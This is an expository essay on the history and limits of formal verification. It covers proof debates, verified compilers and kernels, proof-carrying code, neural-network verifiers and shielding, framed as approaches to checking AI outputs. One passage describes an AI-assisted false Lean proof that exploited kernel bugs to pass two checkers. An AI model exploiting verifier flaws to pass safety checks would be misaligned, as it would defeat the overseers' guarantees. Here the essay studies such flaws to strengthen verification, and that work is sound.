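Several replies appeared in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, compared verifiers to compilers, which people trust without reading the machine code they produce. He also pointed out that if every subroutine has its own precondition and postcondition, changing one subroutine leaves the proofs of the others intact. A program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, one for each subroutine and one for the main program.

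Maurer also anticipated the binary search error, seven years before *Programming Pearls*. Maurer wrote that a proof ignoring limits such as the size of the machine's integers is incomplete until someone supplements it with a proof about the program on the actual machine.

De Millo and colleagues answered that there was no objective evidence that proofs were as good as ordinary testing at raising confidence or finding errors. The cost of proofs also supported their argument. Maurer offered to verify a two-page cheque-writing program for about $10,000, and admitted that this was not cost-effective.

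Maurer had the better argument about reading proofs. A small program can check all 20,000 lines of a proof, so people only need to read the theorem and its assumptions. But they then have to trust the checker, and Harvey Abramson asked in another of the 1979 letters who would verify it.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. Both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers released a fix within about an hour. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar had exploited a different bug in Nanoda, according to Lean (2026).

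De Millo and colleagues were right that attention from other people matters, because a disproof of a famous conjecture was bound to attract experts, while a false proof about a payroll program might not have. Software outside the kernel can also go wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as checked because a function that cuts up text had a fault.

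Later writers have tried to combine the two views. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) agree that proving is a social activity, but they think formal verification is compatible with this and should make collaboration easier. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues suggest that proof assistants could bring the proofs mathematicians write closer to the formal definition of a proof. Lamport, one of the co-authors, had objected in 1979 to settling theorems by "a general election".

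### Does incompleteness rule out proofs about AI?

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that verifying AI has a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use.

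Hasan represents one use of an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and a policy. P(x) means that the output satisfies the policy on that input. The verifier is a formal theory T together with a proof checker. Hasan assumes that T is sound, that a program can list all its proofs, and that it can express statements about P and K. The theorem is that, for every n above some limit that depends on T, no statement of the form

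P(x) and K(x) > n

has a proof in T.

To see why, suppose T could prove such a statement with n equal to one million. We could write a program that goes through T's proofs until it finds a proof of a statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > 1,000,000", then outputs x. The program needs a description of T, which might take 10,000 bits, and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20. So a program of roughly 10,020 bits outputs x, although T has proved that no program of a million bits or fewer can do so. Since T is sound, this is impossible.

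The argument never uses P. Without P, the result is Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem that a formal theory cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain limit.

Hasan also assumes that, for some fixed d and infinitely many lengths m, at least one in every 2ᵈ strings of length m satisfies the policy. There are too few short programs to produce all these strings, so some of them must have high complexity. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above any given level of complexity.

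Hasan's conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, which is about proving that a case is both compliant and complex. For safety, we only need to prove that it is compliant. Suppose the policy is that the pump must never run faster than 8 units a minute, and the input includes a long, noisy camera recording. The recording can make x as complex as we like, and since it can be any string, there are many compliant cases. But checking the policy only requires reading one number in the output. An ordinary theory of arithmetic can prove compliance in every compliant case, so the conclusion is false for this policy.

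For other policies, some safe cases have no proof. Suppose the output is itself a program, and the policy is that it must never order more than 8 units a minute. It follows from the halting problem that T cannot prove every compliant program safe. Whether such unprovable cases exist depends on how hard the policy is to check, and a complex input doesn't by itself make checking harder.

Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof, as in output checking. This is sensible, but it doesn't help when T can't prove P(x), because the AI then has no proof to attach.

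Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which puts them among the hardest of the problems whose solutions are quick to check. This is a reason to expect that some cases will be very slow to solve, but we can't infer from it how common those cases are in practice.

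### Designing a system to have a proof

Steve Omohundro, who has worked with Max Tegmark on proposals for provably safe AI, replies that we can design the systems we use to be verifiable, so we don't need to verify arbitrary ones.

If a programming language only allows loops whose number of passes is fixed before they begin, every program in it stops, so the halting problem does not arise. But this restriction rules out some useful programs. A programmer cannot write the Collatz loop in this language without limiting the number of passes, and no program in the language can compute certain functions, such as Ackermann's, even though their computation always finishes. A less restrictive approach is to allow any loop whose author supplies an invariant and a shrinking quantity for the verifier to check.

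De Millo and colleagues remarked in 1979 that verification researchers had already given up on programs in general and were concentrating on "verifiable" ones, and on languages that encouraged people to write them. Maurer saw nothing wrong with that. He compared the opposing argument to saying that because we cannot prove that all halting programs halt, it is futile to try to prove that any of them does.

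Omohundro's reply answers the impossibility theorems, which show only that no verifier can accept every safe system, but it doesn't show that systems designed for verification can do everything people want from AI. He is mainly concerned with protecting software, cryptography and hardware from attacks by AI, and he expects a dangerous period in which older systems not designed for verification remain vulnerable. Neural networks, which nobody designs around a proof, are harder to verify.

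How far formal verification can go is therefore a practical question. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues wrote that nobody had verified a single working system. Researchers have since verified compilers and operating-system kernels that they designed for verification, but the work took years.

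## The first large verified systems and what their proofs left out

In 1979, De Millo and colleagues doubted that anyone would read program proofs. The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that even a perfect proof would cover only the algorithm and not the running program. We can prove things about an algorithm, he argued, because it is an abstract object, like a triangle, but a running program is part of a physical machine, and we can only learn from experience what a physical machine will do. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

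For example, we proved that the division program gives 3 remainder 2 when it divides 17 by 5, but no proof can rule out a faulty memory chip in the laptop that runs it.

### The replies to Fetzer

Ten verification researchers wrote to the journal to call Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". In their letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), they protested that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare had promised one. He denied having called verification useless, and said he only wanted people to stop pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

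Hoare wrote in 1969 that one can in principle work out, from a program's text alone, all the consequences of running it "in any given environment". That phrase affects how much he was promising. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), quoted the sentence without it, and the mathematician Richard Dudley complained. Barwise replied that "environment" was ambiguous. If it meant the physical machine, he said, Fetzer was right that such proofs were impossible. Proofs about a mathematical description of the machine were possible, but only as useful as the description was accurate.

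William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, who also wrote to the journal, readily called verification a physical science whose aim is accurate prediction. They argued that a sufficiently detailed description of a computer, down to its logic gates, differs very little from the machine. In their view, anyone who denies that mathematics can usefully describe a physical gate must also deny that physics is possible.

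Avra Cohn, a Cambridge researcher who had also written in against Fetzer, had a practical reason to share some of his worry. She had worked on proofs about Viper, a microprocessor that the UK Ministry of Defence had designed for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. Viper was on sale as a "verified" chip, but Cohn explains in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the verification was very limited. The designers had described the chip at several levels of detail, and she had finished only the proof connecting the two most abstract levels. Both levels used the same expression for the chip's arithmetic unit, and the proof never depended on what that expression meant, so it would have worked equally well for a chip that couldn't add.

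The Viper project also found errors in the descriptions, although the manufactured chips didn't seem to have them. Cohn once swapped the names of two lines while turning a circuit diagram into logic, and derived plausible results from the faulty version before noticing. As she put it, a proof relates two models, and nobody can prove that one matches what the designers intended or that the other matches the chip.

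I think Fetzer was right about what a proof can establish, but whether proofs make real programs more reliable is an empirical question.

 In 1988 there was little experience to go on, because almost nobody had verified a program that people used.

### CompCert, a verified compiler

If a compiler mistranslates a program, a proof about the source code no longer applies to the code that runs. Xavier Leroy's team therefore built CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C called Clight, and proved it correct with the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq).

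Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gives the theorem. For every source program S, every compiled program C and every behaviour B other than "going wrong",

if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B.

Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler accepts S and produces C. S ⇓ B means that S runs with behaviour B, which includes all its input and output and whether it stops. So if the division program prints 3 and 2, its compiled version does too. Likewise, if someone has proved that S meets a specification of its behaviour, C meets it too.

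"Going wrong" means doing something that C leaves undefined and that could crash the program, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem doesn't cover source programs that do this, so someone has to rule it out separately. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, just as a verifier that rejects everything is sound. The theorem therefore doesn't show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile, which Leroy leaves to ordinary testing.

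CompCert translates in 14 passes, using 8 intermediate languages. The whole chain preserves behaviour if each pass does, so the team could prove the passes one at a time. A pass can also rely on output checking, in which unverified code transforms the program and a verified checker compares the code before and after, rejecting the result unless it can establish that the two behave alike. Leroy shows that this gives as strong a guarantee as verifying the pass itself.

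The original proof covered the steps from Clight to assembly code for PowerPC processors. It left out the parser and other software that turn a C file into Clight, as well as the assembler and linker that produce the executable. Regehr, who has spent years testing compilers, points out that the mathematical definitions of the two languages also have to be right. The personal website andygauge gives rough figures of 100,000 lines of Coq for a 10,000-line compiler, and six person-years of work.

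### seL4, a verified kernel

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so an error in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification allows. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers kept it small by moving jobs such as controlling devices into ordinary programs.

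The theorem is that the C code *refines* an abstract specification, meaning that the specification allows everything the code can do. For example, when the kernel chooses which program runs next, the specification allows it to pick any program that is ready, or none. A more detailed description, between the specification and the code, has programs take turns in order of priority. The C code does the same using arrays and pointers.

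To prove refinement, one defines when a state of the detailed version matches a state of the abstract version. One then shows that, from matching states, every step the detailed version can take has a corresponding abstract step that leads to matching states again. The match is therefore an invariant that holds however long the kernel runs. Klein and colleagues did this twice, once between the specification and the middle description and once between the middle description and the C code.

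In the model, the other programs on the machine are the kernel's surroundings and can do anything with the memory they can access. The theorem therefore covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If its assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an infinite loop or take it over with a badly formed request.

The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, which developed it, says that the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of C it verified. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were spent on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and libraries.

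Most of the effort went into invariants, and the team proved more than 150 of them. One is that whenever a particular kind of permission to reply to a program exists, that program is waiting for a reply. A change anywhere in the kernel could break an invariant like this, so the team had to check it against every operation.

Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on another version of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in the code. The proof revealed another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typos, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

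De Millo and colleagues had doubted that an old proof would be much use after a program changed. For seL4, the old proof's usefulness depended on the change. Adding a system call that combined several existing ones took a day to program and less than a week to verify. Another feature affected less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and verifying it took about a year of one person's time.

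Klein and colleagues listed what they had assumed:

- the C compiler was correct
- the assembly code was correct
- the code that starts the kernel, about 1,200 lines, was correct
- the kernel managed the processor's caches correctly
- the hardware worked as described

These belong to the *trusted base*, everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. The trusted base also includes the proof checker and the specification. Klein and colleagues conceded that a cynic could say their proof showed only that the code had the same bugs as the specification. They replied that the specification was a third as long as the code and used simpler concepts, so its mistakes were easier to find.

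In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a later proof that the kernel's machine code correctly implements its C code. This proof removes the compiler used to build the kernel from the trusted base.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

Experts spent years proving CompCert and seL4 correct. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed another approach, which requires every incoming program to come with its own proof. Their example was a packet filter, a small program that picks out the network data an application needs. It runs fastest inside the kernel, but a faulty or malicious filter could do great damage there.

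Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called their solution *proof-carrying code*. It works as follows:

1. The kernel's owner publishes a safety policy, which defines exactly what a filter may do.
2. Whoever writes a filter compiles it, proves that the compiled code obeys the policy, and sends the code and the proof together.
3. The kernel works out from the code what needs proving, and checks that the proof establishes it.
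4. If the check succeeds, the kernel runs the filter. Otherwise it refuses.

Suppose that a filter may read only the packet it has received, and that every packet is at least 64 bytes long. If we number the bytes from 0, a filter that reads byte 12 needs a proof that

12 < n for every n ≥ 64,

where n is the length of the packet. Now suppose an attacker changes the 12 to 70. The kernel now needs a proof that 70 < n for every n ≥ 64. This is false when n is 64, so a sound checker will reject whatever proof the attacker sends. If the attacker changes the 12 to 20 instead, the old proof may or may not still fit, but the filter is safe either way.

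The kernel must generate the statement to be proved itself, because otherwise an attacker could attach a valid proof of something irrelevant. It doesn't need to identify the filter's author or check a signature from a trusted party. In Necula and Lee's experiments, each proof was checked once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran without further checks. Their filters were faster than those protected by the usual methods, which check a program's actions while it runs.

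Output checking for AI has the same structure:

| Proof-carrying code | Output checking for AI |
|---|---|
| Untrusted author of the filter | AI system |
| Compiled filter | Plan, action or program that the AI proposes |
| Safety policy | Safety specification |
| Description of what each machine instruction does | World model |
| Proof checker in the kernel | Verifier |

The limits carry over too, since a filter can obey the policy and still pick out the wrong packets.

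The biggest difference is in the world model. A packet filter acts on a computer's memory, and the processor's manufacturer publishes what each instruction does to it. No such document exists for a drain, let alone for the people an AI system might deal with.

### Where verified systems still fail

Researchers have traced errors in verified systems to unverified parts, wrong specifications, and wrong assumptions about the systems' surroundings.

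The best evidence about unverified parts comes from compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) present Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. If two compilers translate the same valid program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

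CompCert had bugs too, but Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, notes that they were in its unverified parts. By early 2011, the version of CompCert then under development was the only compiler in which the random testing tool Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, despite about six years of processor time, according to a passage from the Csmith study quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of translation in all the other compilers. It found none there in CompCert, though random testing can't show that no errors remain.

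*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network. Some of the bugs could crash servers or make them return wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the tools, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the rest of the computer (quoted in Faria, 2017, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*). The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers cooperate, and found none.

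They contrasted this with the many known protocol bugs in unverified systems. Derek Jones (2017), in the same mailing-list discussion, objected that the fair comparison is with systems whose developers spent the same resources on other techniques. Neither study made that comparison. Klein and colleagues estimated that building and verifying a second kernel like seL4 would take 8 person-years, about twice the standard estimate for an unverified kernel. They didn't measure how reliable a kernel would become if its developers spent the extra 4 person-years on testing.

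A specification can be wrong because it omits a requirement. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the Fonseca study, gives the example of requiring a system to carry out each request at most once. Suppose an operator asks a system to add 8 units to a tank, gets no reply because the network lost it, and asks again. If the specification doesn't require the system to recognise the repeated request, a system with a correct proof may add 16.

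Rowhammer is a hardware fault that violates an assumption about a program's surroundings. Programs, and proofs about them, normally assume that a value in memory stays the same until something writes to it. But Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can disturb the electrical charge in nearby rows and change the data there. *RowHammer* (2016) reports that 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested had the fault, including all those made in 2012 and 2013. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) showed that an attacker could use it to break through the protection between programs.

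The oldest faulty memory module in the tests dated from 2010, a year after Klein and colleagues published their proof. They had listed correct hardware as an assumption, so their theorem was still true. But it did not apply to a machine with faulty memory, and nobody could have discovered the memory fault by rereading the proof.

A computer's surroundings are even harder to describe than the computer itself. Brian Cantwell Smith warned of this problem in 1985, citing a missile-warning system that reported the moon as an attack because its designers hadn't thought of lunar reflections. Barwise thought modelling a computer was easy compared with modelling its users and everything else it has to deal with, and he expected the worst trouble in uses such as air traffic control.

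### Was Fetzer right?

Rowhammer is the kind of failure Fetzer had in mind, and no proof about a program could have excluded it. But proving seL4 correct removed 144 defects that earlier use had missed, and long searches by outsiders found no errors in the middle stages of CompCert or in the verified protocols. These results contradict the claim that there was little to gain from trying to guarantee reliability. Bevier, Smith and Young had summarised Fetzer's argument as ending with that claim, and he had accepted their summary with only a reservation about its first premise.

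The errors that remained were in the trusted base, so developers know where to test. Paulson reports that seL4's developers still test the code they assumed to be correct, the kernel's speed, its unverified configurations, and whether its interface is what they intended. Such testing works best when the trusted base is small. In 2024, critics revived Fetzer's objection and applied it to AI, where the trusted base would include a model of whatever part of the world the AI can affect.

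## Proofs about neural networks and the move to checking outputs

The researchers who verified seL4 knew what each part of the kernel was for and turned that knowledge into invariants. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a neural network. Its behavior depends on its parameters, the many numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. No designer chose these numbers or gave them a meaning. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Reluplex* that the structure of large networks makes them incomprehensible to humans, so reasoning about them by hand is impossible.

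Neural networks are in one respect easier to verify than ordinary programs, because most have no loops. They multiply, add and apply a simple function a fixed number of times, so they always stop, and nobody has to find a loop invariant. For many networks, a computer can in principle determine whether inputs in one range always give outputs in another, but the time this takes is a problem.

Another difficulty is stating what to prove. Suppose a network takes in a camera image and reports whether it shows a pedestrian. Its postcondition would have to be a mathematical condition on the pixels that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. If anyone could write that condition down, there would have been little need to train a network. Seshia and colleagues raise the same problem for a module that distinguishes people from other objects.

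Researchers therefore often prove robustness instead. They take one image that the network labels correctly and prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This needs no definition of a pedestrian, but it covers only images nearly identical to one somebody has already labelled.

### Bounds and case splits

A typical network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up values from the layer before, multiplying each by a parameter, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common choice is

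ReLU(z) = max(0, z),

which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0.

Here is a network with two units. The input x is between −1 and 1, and the output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

We want to prove that y ≤ 1.5. This is true because y is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1.

The simplest method works out the lowest and highest value each unit can output. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove y ≤ 1.5 because the method treats the two units as independent, when y could only be 2 if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods like this can make "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", but says they work well in practice.

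We can repair the proof by splitting it into two cases, each of which involves only ordinary algebra and no ReLU. If x is at least 0, the second unit gives 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is below 0, the first unit gives 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

One split was enough here because the sign of x determines the signs of both units. In general, each unit whose sign is undecided may need its own split, and each split doubles the number of cases. With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

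Better bounds can avoid some of the splitting. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which meets it at both ends. Using this line for both units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels because the lines record how each unit depends on the input. This proves the property without any splits. In a bigger network, the gaps between the lines and the true values build up from layer to layer, so a tool usually alternates between computing bounds and splitting cases where the bounds are too loose.

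### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes in five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

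Testers had run earlier versions of the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs are continuous, so an input between any two tested ones could still produce a bad advisory. Existing verification tools were no help because they could handle only 10 to 20 units in a single layer.

Katz and colleagues built their tool, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Apart from its ReLUs, a network is such a system. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function, and corrects these violations one at a time. It splits a unit into cases only after correcting it five times. Often, once it had split about a tenth of the units, the tightened bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

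These are some of the results:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (first of two versions) | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
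| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

The first property took about 1.5 million splits, which is a lot, but nothing like 2³⁰⁰.

The counterexample in the last row showed a fault in the network, which disagreed with the table it was meant to replace. Its developers planned to retrain it. Another property was false for 35 networks, but the fault was in the specification. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and slow. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, however, and the researchers decided this was acceptable.

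None of the properties states that the aircraft won't collide. Proving that would take a world model of how aircraft move and respond to the advice, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Their argument starts from a puzzle called 3-SAT, which gives a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

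1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

equals 1 if at least one part of the condition is true, and 0 if none is. A network can compute one such expression for each of n conditions and add them up, and the total reaches n only if every condition holds. So anyone who could always determine quickly whether a network's output can reach a given value could also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. (Some extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

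This means that some safe networks have no short proof certificate in any proof system, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is wrong. When a network does violate the specification, the offending input is short evidence of the violation, and anyone can check it by running the network.

### What current tools can verify

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main track of the latest one had 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines case splits with straight-line bounds like the ones above, which it computes on graphics processors. The second-placed tool settled only 56 fewer. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built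 it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The ACAS Xu networks are now a routine part of the competition, with a limit of 116 seconds for each problem. The competition's largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. Some of its problems allow a change to a single pixel, and others allow changes to all 150,528 values in the image.

These figures make the tools look more capable than they are, for two reasons. First, a network's type affects how hard it is to verify, as does its size. Language models are transformers, which use more complicated operations than plain ReLU networks. The benchmark for image-classifying transformers has two networks, with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The researchers who supplied them made them shallow and narrow so that tools might be able to verify them, and the networks classify only about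 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

The other reason is that a success rate depends on who picks the problems. For a new benchmark this year, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods designed to make proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The tool ran out of time on 5% of the problems overall, and on 14% for the worst network. One of the six classifiers labelled 84% of ordinary images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66% that the label would stay correct after any small change to the image.

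The proofs are also less reliable than those about seL4. The competition's organizers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they don't ask for a proof certificate when a tool reports that a property holds. They accept the report unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so the whole tool is in the trusted base. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample; α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require certificates.

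Daggitt (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, writes that a decade of progress in verification has covered "small-to-medium-sized neural networks". Daggitt adds that verification tools have been harder to use in practice than expected, because people have to combine them with other kinds of reasoning.

### Why the weights of a language model are out of reach

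Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argued that the weights of an AI model, which are most of its parameters, are "completely intractable to reason about". Hatfield-Dodds has maintained Hypothesis, a widely used testing tool that can also verify some programs, and isn't hostile to verification. The argument is about size, since even a very small language model has a few billion parameters and the leading models have more. At 3 billion, a very small model would have over 20 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16 and about 40,000 times as many as the larger of the competition's two small transformers.

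Faster computers would help with size, but proofs must also account for worst cases. In a podcast episode, AXRP's *40* (2025), Jason Gross described networks as full of small noise that roughly averages out to zero. The noise has no real effect on the output, but this is hard to prove. Suppose 10,000 small contributions each lie between −0.01 and 0.01. If they vary independently, their total will almost always be between −2 and 2, but a proof that uses only the range of each one must allow for totals from −100 to 100. Gross was advising projects that try to retrain networks to suppress the noise.

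It's also unclear what one would prove about a chatbot. The competition includes a language benchmark in which a network must recognise, for example, when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. Its makers took such a sentence, generated variations on it, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around the results. A tool has to prove that a second network, with only about 4,000 parameters, classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model, so a question worded in a way that nobody generated may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

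Hatfield-Dodds's other objection to proofs about weights concerns arithmetic. Verification tools often treat a network's numbers as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. So

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1,

and two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get different outputs from the same network. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that proofs about real numbers are "completely irrelevant".

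Bentley's proof of binary search made the same mistake with whole numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors in Reluplex's own calculations but acknowledged that this didn't guarantee soundness. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to the limit that rounding could determine whether they counted.

Still, "completely irrelevant" goes too far. If a tool proves that y ≤ 1 for real numbers and the specification only asks for y ≤ 1.5, the specification still holds under any rounding error smaller than 0.5. This requires a proven bound on the error, which is possible to get. PyRAT, the third-placed tool in the competition, takes rounding into account when it runs on an ordinary processor. This may not help much for a network with billions of operations, where the worst-case bound on the rounding error could easily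 exceed the margin that the specification leaves, for the same reason that Gross's noise is a problem.

Supporters of provably safe AI mostly accept the point about size. Omohundro replied that people have verified properties of simpler networks, but agreed that the approach is unlikely to be practical for transformers. He therefore proposes "gatekeepers" that stand between a network and the actions it can take. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests using the network only to learn, then extracting what it has learned into ordinary code, and verifying and running that code instead.

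### Specifying the whole system

Seshia and colleagues had moved in this direction in 2016. They set out five difficulties in verifying AI and a response to each.

| Difficulty | Response |
|---|---|
| Nobody can list everything in the surroundings that matters | Work out which assumptions the system relies on, and monitor them while it runs |
| Nobody can specify what the learned part should do | Specify what the whole system should do |
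| The learned part is complicated, and may go on learning after someone has verified it | Replace it in the proof with a simpler model, and have it give explanations with its outputs |
| Most tools answer only yes or no | Build tools that also deal with probabilities and degrees of performance |
| Engineers have no method for making AI systems correct from the start | Generate systems from their specifications, and combine checks during design with checks during use |

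The second response matters most here. For example, a self-driving car might be required to keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. Seshia and colleagues point out that this requirement is fairly easy to write down and doesn't mention the learned part, so nobody has to define what a pedestrian looks like.

But a proof of the property still has to assume something about the learned part. Suppose the car travels at 15 metres a second, takes half a second to react, brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and must stop at least 2 metres from anything in its way. Before it stops, it covers

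15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres.

So the proof holds for stationary objects if the network reports each one while it is at least 32 metres away. Nobody can prove that a camera network does this, because "there is an object 32 metres ahead" is no easier to define in pixels than "there is a pedestrian".

Still, the engineers are better off than before. The network's task is easier, because it can mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post without breaking the assumption. The engineers could add a radar that measures the distance directly. They also know which errors to look for in testing. Seshia and colleagues think an approximate specification of the network is good enough for that purpose, perhaps one that software has inferred from the network's behaviour.

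### Shielding

In some systems, the proof can leave out the network altogether. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed so far. Some of the actions it tries during training may be dangerous, so a separate program called a *shield* blocks only the actions that could lead to a violation of the safety specification.

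One builds a shield as follows:

1. Write the safety specification and a model of the surroundings, each with finitely many states. The model can be an overapproximation.
2. Combine them into a game. In each turn the surroundings make any move that the model allows, and then the system chooses an action. The system loses if it ever violates the specification.
3. Delete every state in which the system has already lost. Then delete every state in which the surroundings have a move that leaves the system with no action except ones that may lead to a deleted state. Repeat until there is nothing more to delete.
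4. While the system runs, allow only those actions that are certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that must never reach 100 litres or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. To reduce wear, the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds after each change.

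The deletions work backwards from an overflow. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, a level of 98 is too high, because 2 more litres would make 100. If it has to stay open for two more seconds, 96 is too high. Opening the valve commits the system to three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is 94 or above. Similarly, the level could fall by 3 litres after the valve closes and before it can open again, so the shield won't let it close until the level is at least 4. The full game has 602 states, and a computer produced the shield in less than a second.

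The states left at the end form an invariant. The system starts in one of them, and every action the shield allows keeps it among them. A computer found this invariant in a model of a tank, whereas nobody could find this kind of statement inside a neural network. As in output checking, the size of the network doesn't affect the proof.

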